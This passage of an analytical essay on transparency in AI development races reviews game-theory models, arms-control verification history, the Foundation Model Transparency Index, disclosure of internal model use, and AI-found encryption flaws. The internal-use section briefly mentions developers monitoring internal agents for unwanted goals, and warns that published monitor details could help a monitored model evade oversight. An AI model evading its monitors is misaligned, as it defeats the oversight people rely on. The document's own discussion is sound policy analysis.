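- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, however quickly they learn about each other.
- If λ lies between that limit and (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain it only when the hidden period is short enough.
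- If λ is higher, they can sustain it whatever the delay, because racing is too dangerous.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and transparency makes a difference only between them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay, *L*. For that to work, the evaluator must be free to tell a developer's rival that the developer has broken the pace. An evaluator that reports only to the developer leaves *L* unchanged. The evaluator would not have to reveal how the developer did it, so training methods could stay secret.

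Sharing the winnings could also make public knowledge less dangerous. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the *Racing to the Precipice* model by having firms pledge to give part of any enormous profits to good causes if they win. If firms pledge half and value the donations as much as their own profits, enmity effectively halves. In the close race above, the leader would then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to abandon the pledge after they learn each other's capabilities. The result assumes that every competitor joins and that the winner pays, but the pledge might be hard to enforce in court against a firm with the world's most powerful AI.

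### Catching teams that cut corners

Knowing how capable a rival is does not show whether it is following safety rules. *To regulate or not* (2019) addresses that problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that seem successful instead of calculating the best one. In its model, teams develop AI over many rounds. Unsafe teams move faster but risk a setback, and others may catch them and make them lose what they would have gained. Some teams stay safe only while their opponents do.

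Here, the chance of detection deters carelessness. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careless team earns 3 in a round and a careful team earns 2. If the careless team has more than a one-in-three chance of being caught and losing the 3, it earns less on average than the careful team. Publishing capability scores or training methods would change this only if it helped someone spot the unsafe work.

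Detection works best in a long race. If a team can win soon, the final prize outweighs anything it might lose along the way, and teams that ignore safety dominate whether or not others reciprocate. If the prize is distant, reciprocity can keep teams safe even when monitoring is difficult. But some long races would benefit society more if teams took greater risks, so a rule that always enforces caution can also do harm. A regulator would have to know how long the race will last, which developers dispute.

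### Warnings that also reveal progress

A developer that reports a danger may unintentionally reveal something about its capability. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory with proof that its model has a dangerous ability. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by repairing software. The warning contains no technical instructions or performance results. But advanced projects find such dangers more often, so a rival that hears the warning may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work.

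Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most by giving a voluntary warning, so they stay silent more often. Their rivals know this, so they treat such a warning as weaker evidence of progress than they otherwise would.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up after a warning only if it thinks the chance that the warning came from an advanced laboratory is at least 60%. If warning is worth 4 units to a laboratory, including any subsidy, 18% of the advanced laboratories and 28% of the others warn, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The probability of an accident still falls by 0.02 percentage points. If a larger subsidy raises the value to 7, more laboratories warn, but the rival speeds up after every warning and the probability rises by 0.08 points. The best value is about 2.5.

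Ding finds that a confidential channel helps much more. At the value of 4, the laboratory can instead report privately to a smaller group of defenders, who provide two-thirds of the protection. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the fall in accident probability grows from 0.02 to 0.16 points. If the rival reacted more often, all advanced laboratories would report privately. Only less advanced laboratories would still warn in public, and the rival would have no reason to chase them.

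The same numbers also allow a comparison of compulsory rules, which Ding does not make. If every laboratory had to publish every such finding, the rival would always speed up and the probability of an accident would rise by 0.2 points, whereas it would fall by 0.4 points if they all had to report confidentially to the smaller group. This favours reporting dangerous findings to the government or a trusted body, provided that it does not leak them and can get defenders to act.

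Ding finds that public warnings reduce accident risk on average, even though rivals react, when a laboratory gets no outside reward and warns only because it would itself suffer from an accident. The pursuit effect also depends on a lead that the rival can still close, because news of an unbeatable lead would discourage the rival.

Real warnings are more complicated than the one in the mathematical model. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious software flaws, it also published performance results, so competitors did not have to guess how capable Mythos was. Public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI did report starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows a company reacting to news of progress, which supports only part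 of Ding's argument.

### What each result depends on

The models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since most of them change a different piece of information.

| Model | What becomes known | Who learns it | Effect on risk | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability | All teams | Higher in close races, lower in lopsided ones | Each team chooses once, and the top score always wins |
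| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability | The rival state | Lower if luck matters, often higher if small leads decide the race | Neither side can respond or make an agreement |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping | That a firm has stopped | The rival firm | Usually lower if the news is fast | Stopping is permanent |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | Undeployed capability | The rival firm | Lower at intermediate danger | Firms can respond, and a disaster ends both firms' profits |
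| *To regulate or not* | Unsafe conduct | Whoever can penalise it | Lower if detection is likely enough | Losses from detection outweigh the gain in speed |
| Ding | Danger, and indirectly capability | Defenders and the rival | Depends on rewards and on the channel | Advanced laboratories find more dangers and lose more from pursuit |

None of the models in the table covers publishing training methods. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. If publishing methods let more firms compete at the frontier, that would support Bostrom's worry about crowded races. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager (2022), shows how sharing knowledge can instead encourage restraint, with a leader giving a laggard other technical discoveries and the laggard agreeing in return not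 to pursue a risky technology. When being first is very valuable, this exchange works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

The models also leave out the possibility that an inspection exposes weights or training methods to the rival, although this kind of risk is central to Coe and Vaynman's account of monitoring between states.

### What a model without data cannot show

These models provide counterexamples to general claims about openness. Anyone who argues that openness about capability must speed up a race, or must calm it, has to explain why the cases above do not apply. The models cannot establish which case the AI industry is in, because that depends on enmity, decisiveness, the rate of disaster and the time before rivals notice a change. Researchers choose those numbers to illustrate their arguments, so Ding's hundredths of a percentage point are not estimates of real accident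 risk.

The models also assume that developers pursue their goals consistently and understand the game they are playing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about how players behave. Their choices depended on what the opponent did and on who was ahead, which fits the idea that players who fall behind take less care over safety. But these findings came from exploratory analysis of a short game in which carelessness endangered only the player who chose it. The versions of the game differed only in the size of that danger, so the experiment did not test what happens when players know more about each other.

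To test the models on real companies, researchers would need to know what a rival had planned before a disclosure and what it did afterwards. Ding proposes comparing the dates of the rival's actions with its existing computing and deployment schedules, which companies normally keep secret, and distinguishing faster capability work from defensive measures.

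## What nuclear, biological and chemical arms control shows about inspecting rivals

Most models of AI races leave out the risk that an inspection will reveal secrets to a rival. Governments negotiating over weapons have worried about this for a century, and their records show what they offered, what they refused and why.

### The Manhattan Project and Bohr's open world

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, hid its work from Germany, the Soviet Union (then an ally) and almost all of Congress. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Soviet intelligence already knew a great deal, because Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, had separately passed on information about the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

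The case fits Kokotajlo's argument about spying, but the secrecy still had some value. Germany learned little, and the Soviet Union needed four more years to find uranium and build reactors. A rival that stole an AI training method but was short of chips would face a similar delay.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought secrecy would lead to an arms race. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before it was ready, so that talks on joint control could begin early. They refused, and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. In 1950 he wrote an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", in which countries would have free access to information about each other. No government tried this, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

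In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the dangerous stages of atomic energy production and inspect the rest. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that the Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviets considered inspection without disarmament "tantamount to espionage". The order mattered because only the United States had the bomb. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own project while the United States was still armed.

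### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to verify, because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), experts from both sides concluded in 1958 that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit some of the sites where the instrument readings were ambiguous.

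The Americans first wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. They later came down to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 to seven. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961, complaining about "NATO spies", and then said it might accept two or three. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials came away from conversations held without an interpreter believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

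In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ruled out inspections altogether. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors.

The Soviet fear of spying was at least partly sincere. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The fear was also partly justified, since President Eisenhower had seen inspection as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff were another obstacle. They wanted to continue testing to keep the American lead in nuclear weapons, and would probably have opposed a complete test ban no matter how many inspections it included.

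The Limited Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but underground testing became routine and the arms race continued. An AI agreement could likewise fail to stop a race if governments limited only what they could already see, such as the construction of large data centres, and not the work inside them.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the problem mathematically. One state might secretly arm, while another watches it and can respond by attacking or building more weapons. The watcher offers the first state a better settlement of their disputes if it agrees not to arm. Both will keep the bargain only if it meets two requirements.

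The first is transparency, meaning that the watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating. In the model, the first state will not cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than with its punishment, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ slightly reduces the value of later gains. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect from cheating.

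Suppose the two states are disputing something worth 100 (all figures here are invented). A conflict would leave the watcher with 50 and the other state with 30, and would destroy 20. A secret new weapon would give the other state 80 instead of 30. If λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, the watcher has to detect at least 16% of unsuccessful attempts in each period. If its spies and satellites can do that, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

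If they cannot, the second state has to let inspectors in, and the deal must also meet a security requirement, because the inspectors may find out where the state keeps its forces or how weak they are. If the watcher learns too much, it will do better by breaking the deal and using what it learned. With the same figures, this happens once inspections raise the watcher's expected share from a conflict above about 65. If 16% detection requires inspections that raise the share to 70, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

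Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. So fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is so rare. The severity of the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting other secrets depends on how closely inspectors must look and which secrets are kept in the same place.

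Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because factories could switch from civilian to military production and only inspectors could check them. The British Admiralty opposed inspections, which would have revealed that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

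Iraq shows that refusing inspection does not prove a violation. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this largely to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The inspectors needed to see his palaces and question the office that had concealed the weapons programmes, and that office also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI developer or government that turns inspectors away could likewise be hiding a breach or protecting an unrelated secret.

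The trade-off can also become milder. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower ones. At one factory, the Americans planned a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. AI companies may have similar motives when they call information sensitive.

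These cases cover different periods and weapons, which makes the theory more convincing. But Coe and Vaynman have to infer how severe the trade-off was from what officials said, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can claim to fear spying.

### Telling a weapon from ordinary industry

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine how two features of a technology can worsen the trade-off between transparency and secrecy: how hard it is for an observer to distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they see more that has nothing to do with the agreement when the technology is widespread.

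| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Widespread use** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: no agreement. Biological weapons: an agreement without inspectors |

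The same equipment can enrich uranium for power plants or for bombs, so outsiders cannot judge an enrichment plant's purpose without going in. Most states without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but nuclear plants are isolated from most other industry and reveal little about a country's conventional forces. The inspections also helped West Germany show that it was not building a bomb.

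The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme, partly under the cover of a civilian drug-making organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would endanger biodefence and trade secrets without catching cheats.

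The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a large commercial industry can be inspected. Its managed access rules let a site's managers remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. They can also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, managers must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever they have hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

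By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, under inspectors' supervision. But the treaty has not eliminated undeclared weapons. Its investigators found that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, although Syria had joined in 2013 and supposedly given up its arsenal. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The managed-access rules for these inspections have therefore hardly been tested against a country determined to cheat.

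Vaynman and Volpe examine 24 weapon technologies over 29 periods, and judge that 23 of the periods strongly support their theory and none contradicts it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they classified the technologies themselves. They rate modern biology and chemistry the same way: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, military use is narrow, and civilian use is widespread. Yet they put biology in the worst category, which they call the "dead zone", and chemistry in the more hopeful category with nuclear technology. This makes the theory fit the different outcomes of the biological and chemical weapons treaties. If chemistry belongs in the dead zone, then being in that category does not always prevent arms control.

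They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors could not distinguish military AI from civilian AI without seeing algorithms and training data that states will not reveal. They therefore reject proposals for an AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. But they think governments can make the distinction clearer, for instance by running military AI on separate hardware. As a precedent, they cite long-range missiles, which looked like space launchers in the early 1960s but became easy to tell apart from them once the superpowers put the missiles in underground silos.

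Coe and Vaynman's pessimism applies mainly to agreements that restrict military uses. If an agreement covered every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would not need to distinguish military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1920s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to identify the military ones. Compliance would have been easier to check, but the ban would have done enormous harm to civilian life. Requiring developers only to declare large training runs would do much less harm than a ban, though inspectors might still see commercial secrets.

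### Who decides how much checking is enough

In 1963 no instrument could have determined whether three inspections were too few or seven too many. This point is central to the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's work on verification. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), she finds that states agree on verification when influential people at home and abroad want the treaty and consider the drawbacks tolerable. Opponents use the real difficulties of verification to block a treaty.

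One example is the dispute over hidden underground nuclear tests, which a country can muffle by setting off the explosion in a large cavity. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay by the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, explains that the method was real but that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to use and what would happen to a country caught using it. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test-ban talks, argues that opponents exaggerated the uncertainties and then presented them as a "fatal flaw".

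Even if adequacy is a political judgement, the technical evidence still matters. Instruments have measurable detection limits and false-alarm rates, and a government that ignored them could sign a worthless treaty. Coe and Vaynman also think Gallagher's explanation is incomplete. In their view, domestic politics is so difficult because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy one country's hawks are usually too dangerous for the other country. Both explanations seem partly right for the test-ban talks.

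Joint technical work can at least narrow disagreements about verification. From 1976, long before governments were ready for a full ban on nuclear tests, an international Group of Scientific Experts developed and tested ways to exchange and analyse seismic data. Their work became part of the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But this took two decades, and the treaty has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, despite the advances in seismology.

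### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems would make one another worse in an AI agreement. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run on covered chips that exceeds a certain amount of compute, and let monitors check it. Runs above that threshold would be illegal only if a country failed to declare them or blocked the monitoring. The agreement is meant to warn each side of what the other is doing, without capping what either may build.

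Laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and request managed access if something looked wrong. Daley assumes that both governments want such warnings. A country that expected a short lead to become a permanent advantage would have little reason to join.

The loop begins with fear of espionage. To confirm that a country's training run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask about chip numbers, network traffic and the training work. The monitor could then learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. The country therefore restricts the data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's domestic opponents use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the original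 fear.

AI speeds up the loop because it can draw conclusions from apparently harmless data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power use and hiring records. A country must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data its rival has stored. Vaynman warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that technology that improves monitoring can also make espionage more effective. Daley concludes that a better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

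Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from anything else they might learn, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore secrets is not enough. The missile-factory sensor of the 1980s did something similar for one simple question. Engineering tests would have to show whether any device can do this for a training run, and Daley calls it conjecture that one could work against a hostile state. Filterability also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the reports with other information.

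Daley also wants independent teams to test possible ways of cheating, under conditions agreed beforehand, and to publish their conclusions without explaining how to cheat. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement was close.

The loop is plausible, but it has not always run in the direction Daley fears. In the test-ban talks, the United States cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven over about three years. In the missile talks, it gave up its demand for unlimited access in favor of a narrower system, and the two sides signed a treaty. Neither case involved monitors that could draw such wide conclusions from limited data, so these cases don't rule out Daley's version for AI.

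Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the 1972 missile limits possible, because each side could count the other's silos without entering its territory. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to the visible differences between missiles and space rockets. Both explanations suggest that AI monitoring should rely as much as possible on what outsiders can already observe.

### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

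A data centre used for frontier training is large and fixed, like a missile silo. It contains thousands of advanced chips, draws a great deal of power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, so a rival can find many such sites from outside. The interwar battleship is an equally good comparison, since it was also hard to hide and slow to build.

A data centre is like a fermenter, a tank that can grow yeast for beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot, serve customers or analyse intelligence. Satellite images do not show which, and an inspector who examines the work closely may see valuable secrets unrelated to the agreement. The most relevant precedent for inspecting the work while protecting those secrets is managed access at chemical plants.

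Two supposedly new features of AI have partial precedents. A thief can copy model weights, much as a thief can grow a large stock of germs from a stolen sample. Better algorithms can make a compute threshold obsolete by producing a more capable model from the same compute. Similarly, after the superpowers limited their missile launchers in 1972, they put more warheads on each missile. However, algorithms may improve faster than treaties can change, and Daley points out that a model can also gain abilities from extra compute when it is used, without a new training run.

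Timely warning is harder to get with AI than with battleships. A battleship took years to build, so a rival that discovered one halfway through could respond. A training run lasts weeks or months, and the developer can copy the result as soon as it finishes. Monitors who discover an illegal run afterwards are too late to give a warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance.

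AI could help governments both to verify a treaty on AI and to evade it, which was not true of the technology covered by any earlier treaty. Building better bombs, for example, did not make seismographs better at detecting explosions. A more capable AI model could analyse monitoring data for one government and help another disguise a training run, and it might also make both governments more anxious to win the race. Negotiators would have to set detection standards while the abilities of both monitors and cheats were changing.

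## What AI developers disclose and what they withhold

Most people outside an AI company know only what the company chooses to publish. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have measured these disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build other products. Supporters of disclosure cite the index's 2024 edition as evidence of secrecy.

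### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. It judged each company on one flagship model. Thirty-four questions cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

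The team invited 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team searched public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then correct errors or publish more information, and the average score rose by about ten points.

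The final average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The developers of the best-known models scored much lower: Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14.

Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made many of the others harder, so the fall from 58 to 41 does not mean that companies published that much less. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

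There are better signs that companies have become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

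### What companies reveal least

| Topic | Average score, 2025 | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 15% | Size, languages, subjects, outside access |
| Usage | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |
| Compute | 26% | Computing power, hardware, energy, water |
| Impact | 29% | Which products, businesses and governments rely on the model |
| Sources of data | 31% | Websites, licences, paid workers, AI-generated data |
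| Risks | 32% | Risks considered, test results, outside testers |
| Release | 69% | Stages of release, risk limits, records of changes |
| Rules for users | 69% | Banned uses and how the company enforces the ban |

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind their models. Google, OpenAI and xAI did not reveal basic facts such as model size. Companies were most secretive about compute for the models that probably used the most of it.

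Almost all of the 13 companies publish test scores showing what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

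Wan and colleagues suggest several reasons for this secrecy. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their data, compute is a competitive advantage, and any risks a company publishes could be used against it in court. The researchers conclude that much of the secrecy is a choice, because these pressures affect the whole industry and a few companies still disclose almost everything.

The most transparent companies, IBM and Writer, are weak evidence of how much a frontier developer could disclose without hurting its competitive position. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, whereas a leading system costs hundreds of millions, so they have less of a technical lead to lose. Both also benefit more from openness because they sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for evidence about data and risks before they buy.

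Developers of open-weight models again scored higher on average, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30.

On security, the Index gives some support to the claim that companies could disclose more with little downside. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. Rishi Bommasani helps lead the Index and co-wrote the California report that makes the same claim, so the two are not independent.

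### What a transparency score leaves out

A company earns a point on the Index when it publishes specific enough information. The researchers do not inspect data centres or training records, so a false statement could still earn a point. A company can also earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information. Naming the company that provides the computers counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests. A developer would gain almost no points by showing everything to a government or an assessor, because the Index covers public information.

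Published results do not always help the reader. An independent analyst quoted in Transformer read OpenAI's biological risk tests for its o1-preview model but could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, and suspected that OpenAI could not tell either.

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should first ask who will use a disclosure and for what decision. One of their examples is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, written for governments, security teams and other developers. Its cases include a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Such a report can help another company recognise the same kind of customer. It is also easier to publish than an account of the developer's own mistakes, because the wrongdoers are outsiders and the company stopped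 them.

### Fifteen questions about internal use

The Index mostly covers models that the public can already use, so it reveals little about internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions that developers should answer about the models they use for sensitive internal work. The questions also apply to publicly available models used for this work, since these can do just as much damage inside a training system as unreleased ones.

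| Subject | What developers should disclose | Examples of what companies have published |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; their scores on tests of AI research and programming; their share of the computing power spent on running models internally; any important abilities that public models lack | Anthropic published test results for Mythos, including a leap in hacking ability, before release |
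| Use | The kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | OpenAI reported that researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex |
| Safety measures | The safeguards; how the developer has tried to defeat them; results of tests for unwanted goals and for how easy the model is to monitor | OpenAI described how it watches its internal coding agents for signs of unwanted goals |
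| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; worrying behaviours the developer looks for and its planned responses; how it updates its practices; who has access | Anthropic reported a 24-hour period of safety tests before Mythos went into wide internal use |

None of these published examples shows how long a model works alone or how much of its work a human checks. Both matter for judging how far a harmful change could spread before anyone noticed. Charnock and colleagues recognise that answering all 15 questions would be a burden, and choose four priorities: the behaviours a developer monitors and its planned responses, the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that a human reviews.

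Some information would be risky to publish because details of a monitoring system, for example, could help attackers, or even the monitored model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues consider it safer to describe how a developer trains a model to behave well than to describe the safeguards that catch misbehavior.

Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. A system card could include a section on internal use, but that section would leave out work unrelated to the new model and would appear only if the developer published a card. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although both had promised the White House that they would report on significant new models. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report on internal use at least every 90 days, and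 sooner if that use changes significantly.

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Compulsory publication could also lead a company to avoid looking for problems it would have to reveal, or to cite a careless rival to justify its own standards. Outsiders would also struggle to check what companies published. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead, because a written claim can be held against them later. But this deters them only if someone eventually sees the evidence, as METR did when it examined internal models at four companies.

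### The encryption findings

In late 2026, AI companies had to decide what to reveal about weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. The decision is the hardest recent case for supporters of openness, because the same facts could help defenders repair their systems and attackers break into them. News coverage often confused two separate sets of findings.

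Anthropic published the first set on 30 November. Unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, a leading basis for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Because the research was public, independent cryptographers could examine it, and they judged the attack impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

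The second set remains secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American ones, called for an immediately faster move to post-quantum encryption, citing discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to the government. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

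The two companies wrote that the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", that they did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and that they posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

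OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their methods or say exactly when they discovered the encryption flaws. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected types of encryption or said whether the flaws weaken them slightly or break them completely.

### Who knew, and when

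Without the discovery dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the companies waited before they told anyone. The government knew months before the public did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The public first heard of the discoveries from the government on 2 December, and the companies consulted officials about what else to disclose and when.

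The announcement was confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) quotes an NSA notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies stated that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but readers had no details with which to judge. Rumours spread that common forms of encryption had already been broken. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and an American official told reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

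Secrecy also had drawbacks. Outside experts could correct exaggerated fears about the lattice research within days, but for the second set of findings, the public had to rely on two companies and a government whose first statements seemed to conflict. Naming the affected encryption would have helped banks and software companies decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

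The events resemble the confidential reporting preferred in Ding's model, in which a laboratory warns a small group of defenders before it warns the public. But a small group cannot repair this kind of flaw quietly, because so many organisations use the encryption and each must replace it. A public warning was therefore hard to avoid, and rivals learned from it that there were weaknesses to find.

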